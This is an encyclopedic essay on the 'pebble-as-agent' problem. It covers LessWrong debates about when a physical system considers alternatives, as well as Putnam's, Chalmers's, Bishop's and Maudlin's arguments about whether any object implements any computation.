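# When a physical system counts as considering alternatives: the pebble-as-agent problem

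## What it means for a physical system to have and weigh alternatives

The pebble-as-agent problem, in the philosophy of action and the theory of agency, is the question of what physical fact determines whether an object considers alternatives. The name comes from a 2009 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where a commenter argued that a proposed definition of a decision-making algorithm fits a pebble as well as it fits a person.

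The pebble is usually contrasted with a chess program. A simple program generates the legal moves in a position, scores the position that would follow from each, and plays the move with the highest score. A pebble on a slope rolls until it stops in a hollow. Both are physical objects under the same laws. Voltages in the computer determine the move, much as weight and friction determine where the pebble stops, and someone who knew the exact condition of either could in principle predict what it would do. Yet people readily say that the program considered thirty moves and rejected twenty-nine of them, and nobody says that the pebble considered the other hollows. Neither could have ended up doing anything else, so that cannot be what distinguishes them, if anything does.

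The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a chess program, that means the position on the board, the contents of memory and the instruction about to run. In a *deterministic system*, the present state and the laws fix a single next state, as when a pocket calculator must show 4 after someone enters 2 + 2. The next state is then a *function* of the present one, meaning that each present state has exactly one successor, just as each whole number has exactly one double. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would happen if something were the case that is not, such as "if White had taken the pawn, she would have lost her queen" when White did not take the pawn. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An *alternative*, or option, is an action that a system might be said to be able to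 take, including one it will not take. For example, White has twenty legal first moves in chess and will play one of them.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to people who say that a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done anything else. He challenges readers to explain "could" without using "can", "able", "possible" or any other synonym. His own explanation starts with simple planners, which were among the earliest artificial intelligence programs.

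One method such planners use is forward chaining. The programmer supplies a start state, a goal state and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The program keeps a collection of states it has found a way to reach, which at first holds only the start. It takes a state from the collection, works out which states the available actions would lead to, adds them with the label "reachable", and repeats. If the goal enters the collection, the program has a plan, the chain of actions that leads there, without having carried out any of them. The label passes along chains in the same way that anyone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows how to drive from San Jose to Berkeley.

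A planner labels its basic actions as reachable from the outset, without any search. For example, a person can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break the window, so the person can break the window. No earlier step establishes that the person can throw. Yudkowsky thinks a planner has to work this way, because a program that did not treat its basic actions as reachable would have no space of plans to search.

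A planner can also label options it has ruled out. Yudkowsky's example is a puzzle with three boards, at least one of which the solver must cover with dominoes. If the cells are coloured alternately grey and yellow, every domino must cover one cell of each colour. Only one board has equal numbers of grey and yellow cells, so the solver can rule out the other two without trying any placements on them. Yudkowsky argues that the free-will puzzle arises because people who hear that physics is deterministic label every action but one as ruled out. This conflicts with their sense that several actions are open to them, which comes from the "reachable" label.

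From this he concludes that possibility is part of the planner's map of the world, not the world itself. He puts probability there too. A coin that has landed is already heads or tails, and the fifty-fifty describes the uncertainty of someone who has not looked. He also doubts that any arrangement of particles corresponds to "there are three apples on the table, and there could be four". One commenter, Tom McCabe, offered a physical difference. In the case where there could not be four apples, someone has wired the table to a detonator that goes off if anybody adds weight. This is a good reply, but McCabe himself added that "could" makes sense only once someone has limited which starting conditions may vary. His example allows for adding a fourth apple but not for disconnecting the detonator, and the physical state of the table doesn't determine that limit.

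On Yudkowsky's account, a deterministic planner evaluates states it will never bring about because that is how it selects the one it does bring about. The algorithm computes that if its output were A, then X would follow, and if its output were B, then Y would follow. It ranks Y above X, so it returns B. All but one of these suppositions about its output are false, but the algorithm cannot determine which are false until it has finished running.

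Yudkowsky endorses two statements that seem to conflict about a man who stands near the edge of a cliff and has no wish to die. The man could jump off, yet it is impossible that he will hit the ground, because his brain is such that he will never choose to jump. The "could" in the first statement is relative to the man and means "could if he wanted to", while the second statement describes what will happen, for any observer. Yudkowsky warns against confusing either with a third usage, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses uncertainty, not ability. He told a doubtful reader that choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently, and that choice is present in the brain just as much as addition is present in a calculator.

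A commenter who had taken a class on free will recognised the position as very close to classical compatibilism, the view that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. Yudkowsky adds a mechanism to this older view, and several of the objections readers raised under *Possibility and Could-ness* are to that mechanism.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a clever search skips most of the possibilities. If a system's options are the ones its algorithm examines, then a slow algorithm that examines every possibility has more options than a fast one, which seems absurd. People also regard many actions as possible, such as jumping off a cliff, that they never considered while deciding. Aaronson suggested talking instead about a space of states that exists independently of any algorithm for searching it. This works well in chess, where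 the rules determine which moves are available and the player considers only those the search covers. Outside games, it is much less clear who or what determines the list of available options, and a hillside doesn't come with such a list for a pebble.

Another reader, Joseph Knecht, charged the account with circularity, since "reachable" means "able to be reached". Yudkowsky answered by replacing the word with a nonsense one. The program labels every action "fizzbin", then gives the same label to the reliable consequence of any fizzbin state. If the goal gets the label, the program outputs the actions along the path to it. Transistors can carry out these instructions, which contain no notion of possibility. Knecht objected that it would still be possible to label some states and not others. Another commenter replied that there are only the states the program does label and the states it doesn't.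 That reply seems right about the labelling. But Yudkowsky conceded that the procedure needs a model of the world in which one can set some variable by fiat and compute what follows. The procedure therefore relies on a kind of counterfactual, and the labelling doesn't explain what makes such suppositions true.

A commenter called "poke" raised the objection closest to the pebble problem. Someone ignorant of celestial mechanics might think that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit at any time. After a course in the subject, the same person could still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to, but this means only that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different. The challenge is to explain how the man on the cliff differs from Mars. The account's answer is that nothing in Mars builds up a collection of reachable positions, and its path does not depend on one, whereas the man stays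 where he is partly because of what his brain works out about the fall. But this answer presupposes that we can tell whether a lump of matter contains such a search. This is easy with a planning program, because somebody wrote the program and knows what the labels are for.

### The could/would/should algorithm

In 2009 Anna Salamon, writing on LessWrong, put the idea into the form of a definition. A *could/would/should algorithm* has a list of alternatives a_1, a_2, ..., a_n, which carry the label of actions it "could" take. To each alternative a_i it attaches an expected payoff U(a_i), labelled as what "would" happen if it took that action. It then searches through the payoffs and triggers the action whose payoff is highest. In symbols, it takes the action a_k for which

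U(a_k) ≥ U(a_i) for every i from 1 to n.

If a chess program has three moves to compare and gives them payoffs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, it plays the second.

The definition puts few constraints on the list of actions or the numbers. Salamon noted that one can build such an algorithm around any made-up set of actions and payoffs. A program that assigns 7 to opening a window and 3 to closing it, only because somebody typed in those numbers, meets the definition if it then opens the window.

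Still, she meant it to exclude systems such as rivers, thermostats and evolution, which all change the world in specific ways but, she remarked, have no explicit model of what they could do and what would follow. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which starts the boiler. A could/would/should thermostat would hold two entries, "boiler on" and "boiler off", predict the temperature under each, score the predictions and choose the option with the better score. In an ordinary room, the two devices might switch the boiler at exactly the same moments.

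Salamon did not offer the definition as a solution. She used it to set out four puzzles:

1. Could/would/should algorithms are common, in humans, some other animals and much decision-making software, which suggests that they are useful, but it is not clear why.
2. The explanation most people would give, that hard thinking lets an agent pick the best of several options that are really open to it, fails, because the algorithm is itself a deterministic system that goes through one sequence of physical movements.
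3. The payoffs that a person estimates when considering a chess move presumably have some useful property that arbitrary numbers lack, and it is unclear what the property is or how to compute payoffs that have it.
4. If a system is going to take a_1, then to estimate the payoff of a_2 is to ask what would happen if something impossible happened, and it is unclear how to interpret that question.

The puzzle about impossible actions is the most technical of them. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post from 2010, gives a partial answer in code, using two programs. The first, world(), calls the second, agent(), while computing a payoff. agent() has access to the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then returns the A paired with the largest U it found.

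The post's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard case in decision theory. There are two boxes, and the agent outputs 1 to take only the second or 2 to take both. The first box holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the output is 1 and nothing if it is 2. The search finds that output 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that output 2 implies 1,000, so agent() returns 1. Because the program is fixed, the premise "agent() returns 2" was logically false from the start.

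Although a contradiction implies anything, agent() could prove that output 2 would bring in a billion only if arithmetic were inconsistent. If it found such a proof, it would return 2. The premise would then be true, and world() would have to yield a billion, which it does not do. A deterministic program with full access to its own code can therefore compare outputs it will never give, and their impossibility does not disrupt the comparison.

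The post makes this claim only about a program's reasoning about itself, and acknowledges that the same method fails badly when one agent reasons about another. A commenter added that the argument guarantees that the sentence about the action taken will come true, but gives no clear meaning to the sentence about the action not taken, beyond the fact that the search found a proof of it.

### What a single pebble implies

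The pebble argument starts from a remark in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, a post about lying in which Yudkowsky argues that facts are so closely connected that a liar can seldom cover all the connections. For example, a geologist who is told that a certain pebble comes from the beach at Half Moon Bay may see at once that it does not. Yudkowsky allows that a pebble does not specify the Earth's continents, countries and politics, because other planets could produce the same pebble. But its identity, he writes, "would seem to include our laws of physics". From those laws, a sufficiently able student could see that planets form and guess that the pebble came from one. The student could also learn something about the planet's mass from the pebble's crystals, which grew under gravity, and something about how the planet formed from the pebble's mix of elements. In a footnote, Yudkowsky adds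 the condition that there are "no truly free variables", by which he presumably means features of the universe that its laws leave unsettled.

Readers doubted even this much. One observed that electromagnetism and the nuclear forces hold a pebble together, and that gravity is so weak by comparison that a practically identical pebble might exist under a very different law of gravity. Newton's second law could also fail in a way that greatly affected galaxies without affecting the pebble. Another reader objected that without gravity matter would never have gathered into stars, and there would be no pebbles. But the first reader had supposed a different law of gravity, not its absence, and that narrower doubt looks sound. A pebble obeys whatever laws there are, but it need not carry enough evidence to distinguish them from every rival set of laws.

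## The argument that a pebble weighs alternatives

Silas Barta, a commenter on LessWrong, used Yudkowsky's remark about the pebble against Salamon's definition. Salamon had mentioned in a footnote that a reader of her draft asked what other kinds of agent there could be. Barta replied that he had already made the same criticism in more detail, and he made it again in a comment that starts with people.

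Barta doubted that people fit Salamon's definition. Many human responses come too quickly for the brain to form a separate state for each possible response, evaluate them all and compare the results. Even people who believe they are weighing options, he wrote, usually pick one on instinct and then adjust the evaluation to favour it. A defender of Salamon could answer that following a rule of thumb is a way of evaluating alternatives. Barta thought this would make the definition too broad to be useful.

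Barta then asked what it takes for a system to consider alternatives. If somebody must be able to extract the alternatives from the system with existing methods, people would fail the test, because no technology could find in Barta's brain, for example, that he considered a politer comment and gave it a low payoff. Barta argued that a pebble passes if extraction need only be possible in principle.

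His argument has four premises, the last of which he left unstated:

1. Anyone who observes a pebble can learn the laws of physics from it.
2. Anyone who knows the laws of physics can compute any counterfactual.
3. That person can therefore list what the pebble "could" do and give zero utility (Barta's word for payoff) to everything on the list except the course that obeys the laws.
4. An object is a could/would/should algorithm if someone can in principle extract from it a list of alternatives with payoffs, and it takes the alternative with the highest payoff.

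It follows that the pebble is a could/would/should algorithm. Since the same steps work for any other object, nothing fails to be one.

Barta doesn't need the first premise, which readers of *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* had doubted. Someone who learned mechanics from a textbook and has never picked up a pebble can write out the same list with the same zeros. The premise adds only the misleading impression that the list comes from inside the pebble. A botanist can infer a drought a century ago from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't consult them. A student who infers the laws from a pebble is likewise using it as evidence.

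The second premise is too strong. The laws determine what follows from a given starting state. If a pebble leapt off a slope with nothing pushing it, the laws would already have failed, and nobody could use them to work out where it would land. Barta doesn't need the premise, because he gives the leap a zero whatever would follow it. But that makes his zeros quite unlike Salamon's payoffs, which are estimates of what the agent would get by taking each action. The fourth premise is therefore the important one, and it is the one the replies to Barta disputed.

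### The earlier version with a planet

Barta first made the criticism in a comment on a post in which Salamon outlined her planned series. Salamon asked why one might design an agent that uses the concepts "could" and "should" rather than one that acts in some other way. Barta answered that he could model any object as having a "could" and a "should" with little added complexity. In his example, a planet "should" change its velocity and position as the laws of motion and gravitation require, and it "could" go somewhere else if other bodies had different positions and masses.

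The planet's alternatives are lawful courses in other circumstances, whereas the pebble's are unlawful courses in its actual circumstances. For example, if Jupiter were twice as heavy, Mars would follow a slightly different path, determined by the laws. The difference matters because Salamon's definition requires several actions to compare in one situation, and the planet has only one lawful course per situation. Similarly, a pocket calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 would have shown 9 for 4 + 5, but nobody thinks it considered 9 and rejected it. The pebble is therefore the better example for Barta's purpose, since it at least has a list of alternatives for a single situation.

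Barta also argued that if people and planets are both fully deterministic, "should" must apply equally to both. He wrote that a planet is in the same situation as Yudkowsky's man at the edge of the cliff, because whatever it "wishes", it can only follow the path determined by physics. His conclusion doesn't follow, because deterministic systems can differ in what they do, as a calculator differs from a pebble in being able to add.

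### A payoff table copied from the laws

It is easier to see what is wrong with the pebble's list once the argument is in a general form. Let x be the present state of a system and let f be the function that gives its next state, so that

x_next = f(x).

Treat possible next states as the options, and draw up any list of them that includes f(x). Then define the payoff of each option a as

U(a) = 1 if a = f(x), and U(a) = 0 otherwise.

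Exactly one option on the list has a payoff of 1, and the others have 0. The option with the highest payoff is therefore f(x), which is what the system does next. The construction works for any f, and so for any deterministic system, including the rivers and thermostats that Salamon meant to exclude.

Here it is for a pebble with three options, in three situations:

| Situation | U(roll down) | U(stay) | U(jump up) | What the pebble does |
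|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a steep slope | 1 | 0 | 0 | Rolls down |
| In a hollow | 0 | 1 | 0 | Stays |
| Kicked from below | 0 | 0 | 1 | Jumps up |

The pebble always takes the option with the highest payoff because the payoffs are assigned according to what it does. To fill in a row, one first works out from the weight, the friction and the kick what the pebble will do, and then writes a 1 under that option. The payoffs differ between rows only because the pebble's behavior does, so U is a copy of f in another notation.

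This makes the table useless for prediction, because nobody can complete it without already having the prediction. By contrast, someone who reads the payoffs 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 for three moves from a chess program's memory can use them to predict which move it will play. Barta was right that his way of modelling a planet adds little complexity, since "give 1 to whatever the laws produce" is a short rule, but it doesn't predict anything that the laws did not already predict.

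The copied table also has no use in design. Salamon's outline suggests that limits on computation are part of the reason to build a could/would/should algorithm. The designer of a chess machine cannot work out a reply to every position in advance, but the machine can concentrate its computation on the move it has to answer. A table like Barta's saves no work, because somebody has to find the answer before writing down the payoffs.

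If the person who drew up the pebble's table burns it, the pebble still rolls down the slope. It also rolls down if she keeps the table but raises the payoff of "jump up" from 0 to 5, or if she instead crosses out "roll down", leaving the other two options tied at zero.

The same changes to the chess program alter its play. If someone raises the stored payoff of the third move from 0.1 to 0.9, the program plays that move. If someone deletes the second move from the list, the program plays the first, which has the next-highest payoff. These changes are *interventions*, which alter one part of a system from outside and leave the rest alone. They show that the program's action depends on its payoffs, whereas the pebble's payoffs depend on its action.

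The pebble's numbers are also arbitrary. On the slope, payoffs of 7, 3 and −50 fit its behavior as well as 1, 0 and 0 do, and so do 7, −50 and 3. No fact about the pebble determines whether it would "rather" stay or jump. The chess program, by contrast, stores a ranking of the two moves it rejects, which determines what it would play if the best move were unavailable.

In the discussion of the planet, a commenter objected that Barta's account left no room for error. The planet might want to be a whale and fail, the commenter suggested, and no one could rule this out by watching its orbit. Barta conceded that he had no evidence against this, in the sense in which people can want the impossible. When U is copied from f, such a failure cannot occur, because U assigns 1 to whatever happens. A chess program's payoffs can be mistaken, because it can give a move its highest payoff and lose the queen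 two moves later.

One can also make a copied table for the chess program, with 1 for the move it plays and 0 for the rest. That table leaves out the values 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, but they are still in the program's memory. Having a trivial description of a system is not evidence that a more informative one is false.

Still, the argument shows that the definition of a could/would/should algorithm excludes nothing if it requires only that someone could describe the object as taking the best option on some list. Every river and every rock would then count as one, and Salamon's observation that such algorithms are common, and so presumably useful, would lose its point.

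Barta's argument does not show that pebbles deliberate, and he never said that they do. He wrote that he suspected a hidden assumption about what else an object needs, and that there must be a stronger sense of "evaluating choices" which he did not yet know. His argument is best read as a demand that someone state this extra requirement. Salamon's wording partly states it, since her algorithm must search through the payoffs and then trigger the action, and the pebble's table triggers nothing. But she did not explain what has to happen physically for a system to search a list or consider an item on it, so Barta could reasonably say that he did not know what her definition was meant to rule out.

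### Extracting alternatives and observing them

In the first reply to the pebble argument, a commenter suggested that if it is possible in principle to physically extract a system's alternatives and the utilities attached to them, that should be enough to separate systems that have them from systems that don't, even if we might not always know which kind a given system is. This answers Barta's point about brains well, because the limits of current technology affect what people can find out about a brain and not what is in it. However, it doesn't explain why the pebble fails the test.

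Barta answered that the word "physically" made no difference. He argued that someone who knows the laws of physics can physically extract data "functionally equivalent to alternatives/utility assignments" from any object. His example was a substance that would move to a lower energy state if it met the right catalyst. He concluded that rules for what counts as evidence that a body is considering alternatives would be messier than Salamon thought.

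Barta and the commenter were using "extract" differently. The commenter wanted alternatives that are already in the system, as a tooth is in the jaw before a dentist extracts it. Barta had shown only that one can get alternatives from a pebble by calculation, as an astronomer can get the date of the next eclipse from observations of the moon, even though the date was never in the moon.

The commenter proposed a different wording, under which it must be possible in principle "to observe physical representations of" the alternatives. The commenter was willing to say that the pebble qualified if a process inside it represented the available paths and the utility assigned to each, but there was no evidence of such a process. A person who models the pebble this way may have the representations in their own mind, but that is different from the pebble containing them. The commenter thought there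 was evidence of representations inside chess computers and accumulating evidence of them in the human brain, although people often overstate what neuroimaging studies have found. The commenter agreed with Barta that the rules would be messy but thought there were clear cases on both sides.

This reply depends on a distinction missing from the pebble argument, between internal representations and observers' descriptions. An *internal representation* is a physical part of a system that the system uses to stand for something, such as the stored position that a chess program scores. An *observer's description* is a model of the system that someone else holds and the system does not use. The pebble's payoff table is an observer's description, so burning it makes no difference to the pebble.

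Barta accepted the new wording, provided that someone specified which observations of a system count as evidence that it considered several alternatives. He thought Salamon should have concentrated on that question. He agreed that in a world as limited as chess it is easy to see how considering alternatives is built into the machine, but he wondered about a good chess program that does not search at all.

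The condition is reasonable, but it is harder to meet than the commenter's clear cases suggest. Barta allowed the observations to include "any physically-possible mode of entanglement", meaning any physical connection that makes one thing informative about another. A pebble has many such connections, such as the link between its crystals and its planet's gravity. If carrying information about something were enough to represent it, a pebble would contain representations of many things, and the argument could start again. To exclude the pebble, the condition must also require that the system use the informative part to produce its behaviour. An observer would then have to look for more than a correlation between a system's parts and its possible actions.

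### Nesov's objection

A commenter on Salamon's outline had already proposed defining an agent as an algorithm that takes an input, evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. "Could" then refers to the actions the computation considers, and "should" to the preferences it uses to select among them. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on its internal dynamics. The commenter argued that a planet is not an agent because it performs no computation that anyone could interpret as evaluating several choices, and it certainly doesn't predict their consequences.

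Barta said that he would normally agree, but that if a pebble contains the laws of physics, and the laws are "nothing but a network of counterfactuals", then there must be an isomorphism between a planet and a set of possible consequences. An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between the parts of two things that preserves how the parts are related. But such a match needs parts on both sides. A chess program that compares three moves stores a score for each. If someone describes three possible paths for a planet, the planet follows only one, and nothing in it corresponds to the other two. The function f assigns a next state to every possible state, but at any moment the planet is in only one of those states.

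The definition is weak where it relies on what anyone "could interpret" as evaluating choices, because a determined interpreter may find a way to read almost anything as doing so. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock can count as running any finite computation. Barta rejected this kind of claim.

Another comment in the thread argued that people are made out of meat, so a theory that interprets them as agents ought to be able to interpret a tree or a rock as one too, even if the preference it finds there is ridiculous. The commenter who had proposed the definition replied that the meat clearly carries out a computation of the right type and a tree or rock clearly doesn't. Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier called an agent "one kind of jumble of wires", answered that he was not so much disputing this as saying that he knew of no way to make the judgment precise.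 He added that people who informally sort systems into agents and non-agents are using their own brains to interpret those systems, and that a more rigorous method might find agents where people see none.

Nesov suggested a possible difference between rocks and humans. He expected that interpreting a rock from different arbitrary starting points would lead to different preferences, while the structure of a human might lead different starting points to much the same result. The pebble on the slope fits this account, since payoffs of 7, 3 and −50 suit it as well as 7, −50 and 3. The claim about humans was only a conjecture, because nobody in the thread had a procedure for making such interpretations.

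The proposer of the definition thought that Salamon's question about why one might design such an agent didn't require this kind of precision. That seems right for design, because a programmer who chooses between a search and a fixed rule will know which she has written. This is less helpful for a brain, since it has no programmer who would know.

The thread also includes a case that poses a problem for extraction in principle and doesn't involve pebbles. Suppose that someone has just died in 3000 BC, with no prospect of revival. The dead person has no more influence on the world than a tree has, and differs from it mainly in internal structure. The proposer held that the dead person is no longer running the agent's computation, but that in theory one could still retrieve the algorithm from the brain until it decays. The brain therefore contains something to extract, even though the dead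 person is not considering anything. It might even hold traces of options that the person weighed an hour earlier, which an observer could in principle find. The reply that required observable representations avoids counting the dead person as considering alternatives only because it also required a process that contains those representations. A chess program on an unplugged disk fails that test too, because no such process is running.

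## Whether any object can be read as running any computation

The claim that a running chess program compares its options, but a pebble does not, assumes that there is a fact about which computations an object carries out. Hilary Putnam challenged this assumption in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, which offered a proof that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain broad kind. If he was right, a rock may be running a search through chess moves. This would be a more serious problem for the claim than the pebble argument, because the alternatives would be in the rock and not only in a table that somebody drew up.

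### Putnam's theorem

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the successor of each. The simplest kind takes no input. A traffic light that cycles through green, amber and red on a timer is close to this. Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system, meaning one that light, gravity and other outside influences can reach, implements every automaton of this kind.

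In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) reconstructs what Putnam took implementation to require. There must be a way to match the system's physical states with the automaton's states so that each physical state causes one that matches the automaton's next state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows how easy such a match is to find, using a rock that warms in the morning sun. Suppose that the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and that the rock passes through four temperatures:

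| Time | Temperature | Physical state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 15°C | s_1 | A |
| 8:10 | 16°C | s_2 | B |
| 8:20 | 17°C | s_3 | A |
| 8:30 | 18°C | s_4 | B |

If "A" stands for "s_1 or s_3" and "B" stands for "s_2 or s_4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton's table requires. The method works for any automaton and any number of steps, as long as the rock is never in the same complete state twice. A repeated state would need the same label both times, and that label might be wrong the second time. Putnam argued that ordinary objects never repeat a state exactly, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock always reach them.

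The labels could just as well be "score the first move", "score the second move", "score the third move" and "play the best". The same four temperatures would then count as a search through three options.

Putnam was arguing against functionalism, a view he had helped develop, which holds that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. If the right organisation is that of some automaton, and a rock implements every automaton, then rocks have minds. He claimed less about automata that take inputs and give outputs, since a rock does not receive chess positions and reply with moves. He argued that a system implements every such automaton that gives the same outputs as the system for the same inputs. Even on this weaker claim, a program that searches and a program that reads its moves from a list would implement the same automata if they always played alike,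 and there would be no further fact about which of them had compared moves.

John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He suggested that the wall of a room could, under the right interpretation, count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physics and exists only relative to an observer. On that view, there is no distinction between an internal representation and an observer's description, because a chess program's stored payoffs would also be payoffs only under somebody's interpretation of the voltages.

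### Transitions that did not occur

Chalmers objects to the way Putnam treats the transitions between states. For the rock to implement the automaton, it must be true that if the rock were in A, however it got there, it would go on to B. It is not enough that B followed A on one morning. If a cloud had covered the sun at 8:05, the rock might have cooled instead of going on to B. Putnam had argued that the rock's state determined what came next, but his proof also used information about the outside influences still to come. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "15 or 17 degrees" is not a real physical state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

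Most automata also have states that a particular run never visits. Suppose the table for this one also says that C leads to D and D back to C. Putnam's labels give the rock no counterpart of C or D, so he has matched only one run of the machine. Chalmers therefore requires every state in the table to have a physical counterpart and every transition to be reliable. Putnam had complained that statements about what would have happened depend on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that he needs only a lawful connection, like the one between mass and gravitational force.

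Chalmers then shows that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet this stricter demand. A clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial is any part that can be in many states and stays in whichever one it is put. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Let [i, j] be the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. With the dial at 1, label the states [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and [4, 1] as A, B, A and B. With the dial at 2, label [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2] and [4, 2] as C, D, C and D. If the dial was in fact at 1, the object never entered C, but it would have gone from C to D if the dial had been at 2.

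Putnam's theorem therefore still holds for any object that contains a clock and a dial. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Such an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states, determined by its starting state, until it begins to repeat.

Inputs make the demand harder to meet, because the next state depends on what comes in as well as on the present state. A clock goes through the same series of states whatever happens around it, so it cannot respond differently to different inputs. But an object can still meet the demand if it keeps a record of all its inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 whatever it receives with one that works out at length whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 anyway. If someone adds a dial and an input recorder to the first machine, it meets the conditions for implementing the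 second. Each possible history of inputs puts the recorder in a different state, so one can label that state with whatever the prime-tester would be doing at that point. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows. By the same reasoning, a chess program that reads its moves from a list would implement a search that plays the same moves, as long as it kept a record of the game.

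Chalmers traces the trouble to treating each state as a single unit. A real computer's state consists of many parts that affect one another. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, in which a state is a list of values [S^1, S^2, ..., S^n] and a table gives each part's next value from the current values and the input. To implement one, an object must have a separate physical region for each part, and the transitions must hold for every possible combination of values.

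Consider a search with three options. Three parts hold the payoffs P_1, P_2 and P_3, and a fourth holds the choice C. The rule is

C_next = the i for which P_i is largest, with ties going to the lowest i.

With payoffs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, the choice is 2. If the third payoff had been 0.9, the same parts would have produced 3, and if the second had been 0.2, they would have produced 1. If each payoff can take ten values, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and the four parts must give the right choice for all of them.

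Someone could label the temperatures of four regions of a rock so that they match the run that ends in 2. But the fourth region would also have to change in the right way if the other three had any of the remaining 999 combinations of temperatures, and nothing about how heat spreads through a rock makes that likely. The requirement is stricter if the automaton includes the steps of the search, for example with a fifth part that holds the best option found so far. A list that gives only the final choice for each combination has no such part.

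Chalmers admits that false implementations remain possible in principle. Every part would have to keep a record of the earlier values of every other part, so a system with three parts would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. He thinks no physically possible system could grow like this. He would still prefer an account that excluded such systems, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition in the table, but he leaves the details open. Searle's wall fails because its parts almost certainly do not affect one another as the parts of a running word processor do.

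### Deleted branches and idle machinery

On this account, what a system computes depends partly on what it would have done in situations that never arose. Two arguments, both about conscious experience, are meant to show that these hypothetical responses cannot matter.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) begins with a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel clicks round through three positions, q_1, q_2 and q_3, unless a brake holds it still, and a lamp comes on at one of them. The machine's state table branches because the next position depends on the brake. But if the brake stays off throughout a known period, the wheel goes through q_1, q_2, q_3 repeatedly, and one could label the successive readings of a car's milometer with the same sequence of states.

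Bishop then imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it experiences. The robot looks at a red square throughout, so its input never changes. He deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that the robot does not take. After enough deletions, the robot can only go through one fixed series of states, but every version of it does exactly the same things during the period. If the first robot has a vivid experience of red and the last has none, the experience must have faded somewhere along the way, even though each deletion removed only code that never ran. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if the first robot has experiences, so does any open physical system, and he takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

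According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that the first robot is sensitive to its input and the last is not. Bishop replies by imagining a fault between the robot's camera and its image memory that makes the memory hold a red square whatever the camera points at. The robot is then insensitive to its surroundings, but its program receives the same data as before, so its experience should be unchanged.

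This answer is weaker than it looks, because the damaged robot would still respond if someone changed the contents of its image memory, and the clockwork robot would not. Chalmers had similarly argued in 1996 that people whose senses have failed are still sensitive to input if stimulation of the visual cortex counts as input. But Bishop's first argument does not depend on the damaged robot, and it still has some force.

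Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, keeps the unused machinery in place but inactive. He starts with an ordinary computing machine, Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He supposes that some run of Klara's program produces a conscious experience. He then imagines a second machine, Olympia, in which an arm passes along the troughs and fills or empties each one exactly as Klara would have done on that run. By itself, the arm does not respond to what is in the troughs, so it computes nothing of interest.

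Next, Maudlin connects a float in each trough to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds in the state Klara would have reached at that step. If a trough holds the wrong amount of water when the arm arrives, its float moves and releases the spare copy, which takes over while the arm stops. Olympia would now respond correctly to any contents of the troughs. On the original run, however, none of the floats or spare copies move.

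Maudlin argues that this creates a contradiction between three claims:

1. Running the right program is enough to produce the experience.
2. Nothing can have the experience without carrying out some non-trivial computation.
3. Whether a system has an experience during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

Olympia runs the program, so by the first claim it has the experience. If someone disconnects the spare copies, the arm computes nothing of interest, so by the second claim there is no experience. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, which conflicts with the third claim. Maudlin considers the reply that a difference in what would have happened is a difference in physical activity. He thinks this makes the third claim empty, because a believer in immaterial souls could likewise say that any difference between souls is a difference in physical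 activity.

In reply, Valerie Gray Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin has confused an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Klein (2008) drops the requirement that a system handle every possible input. On his account, computing depends on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so a system can implement a program running on some inputs without the extra machinery for the others. This seems right for searches too. A chess program that crashes whenever two moves tie has still compared the moves when none tie. But then requiring a system to pass all 1,000 tests in the earlier example is too strict, and it is unclear how many it must pass.

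Much of the dispute about consciousness does not carry over to considering alternatives. Maudlin supports his third claim by noting that a pain exists only while someone feels it, so its physical basis should lie in what is happening at the time. There is less reason to believe this about weighing options. A smoke alarm protects a house even on nights without a fire. If someone removes the battery, the alarm no longer protects the house, even if nothing else about the night changes, because protecting a house is partly a matter of what the alarm would do in a fire. Comparing payoffs is also partly a matter of what the system would do if the payoffs were different.

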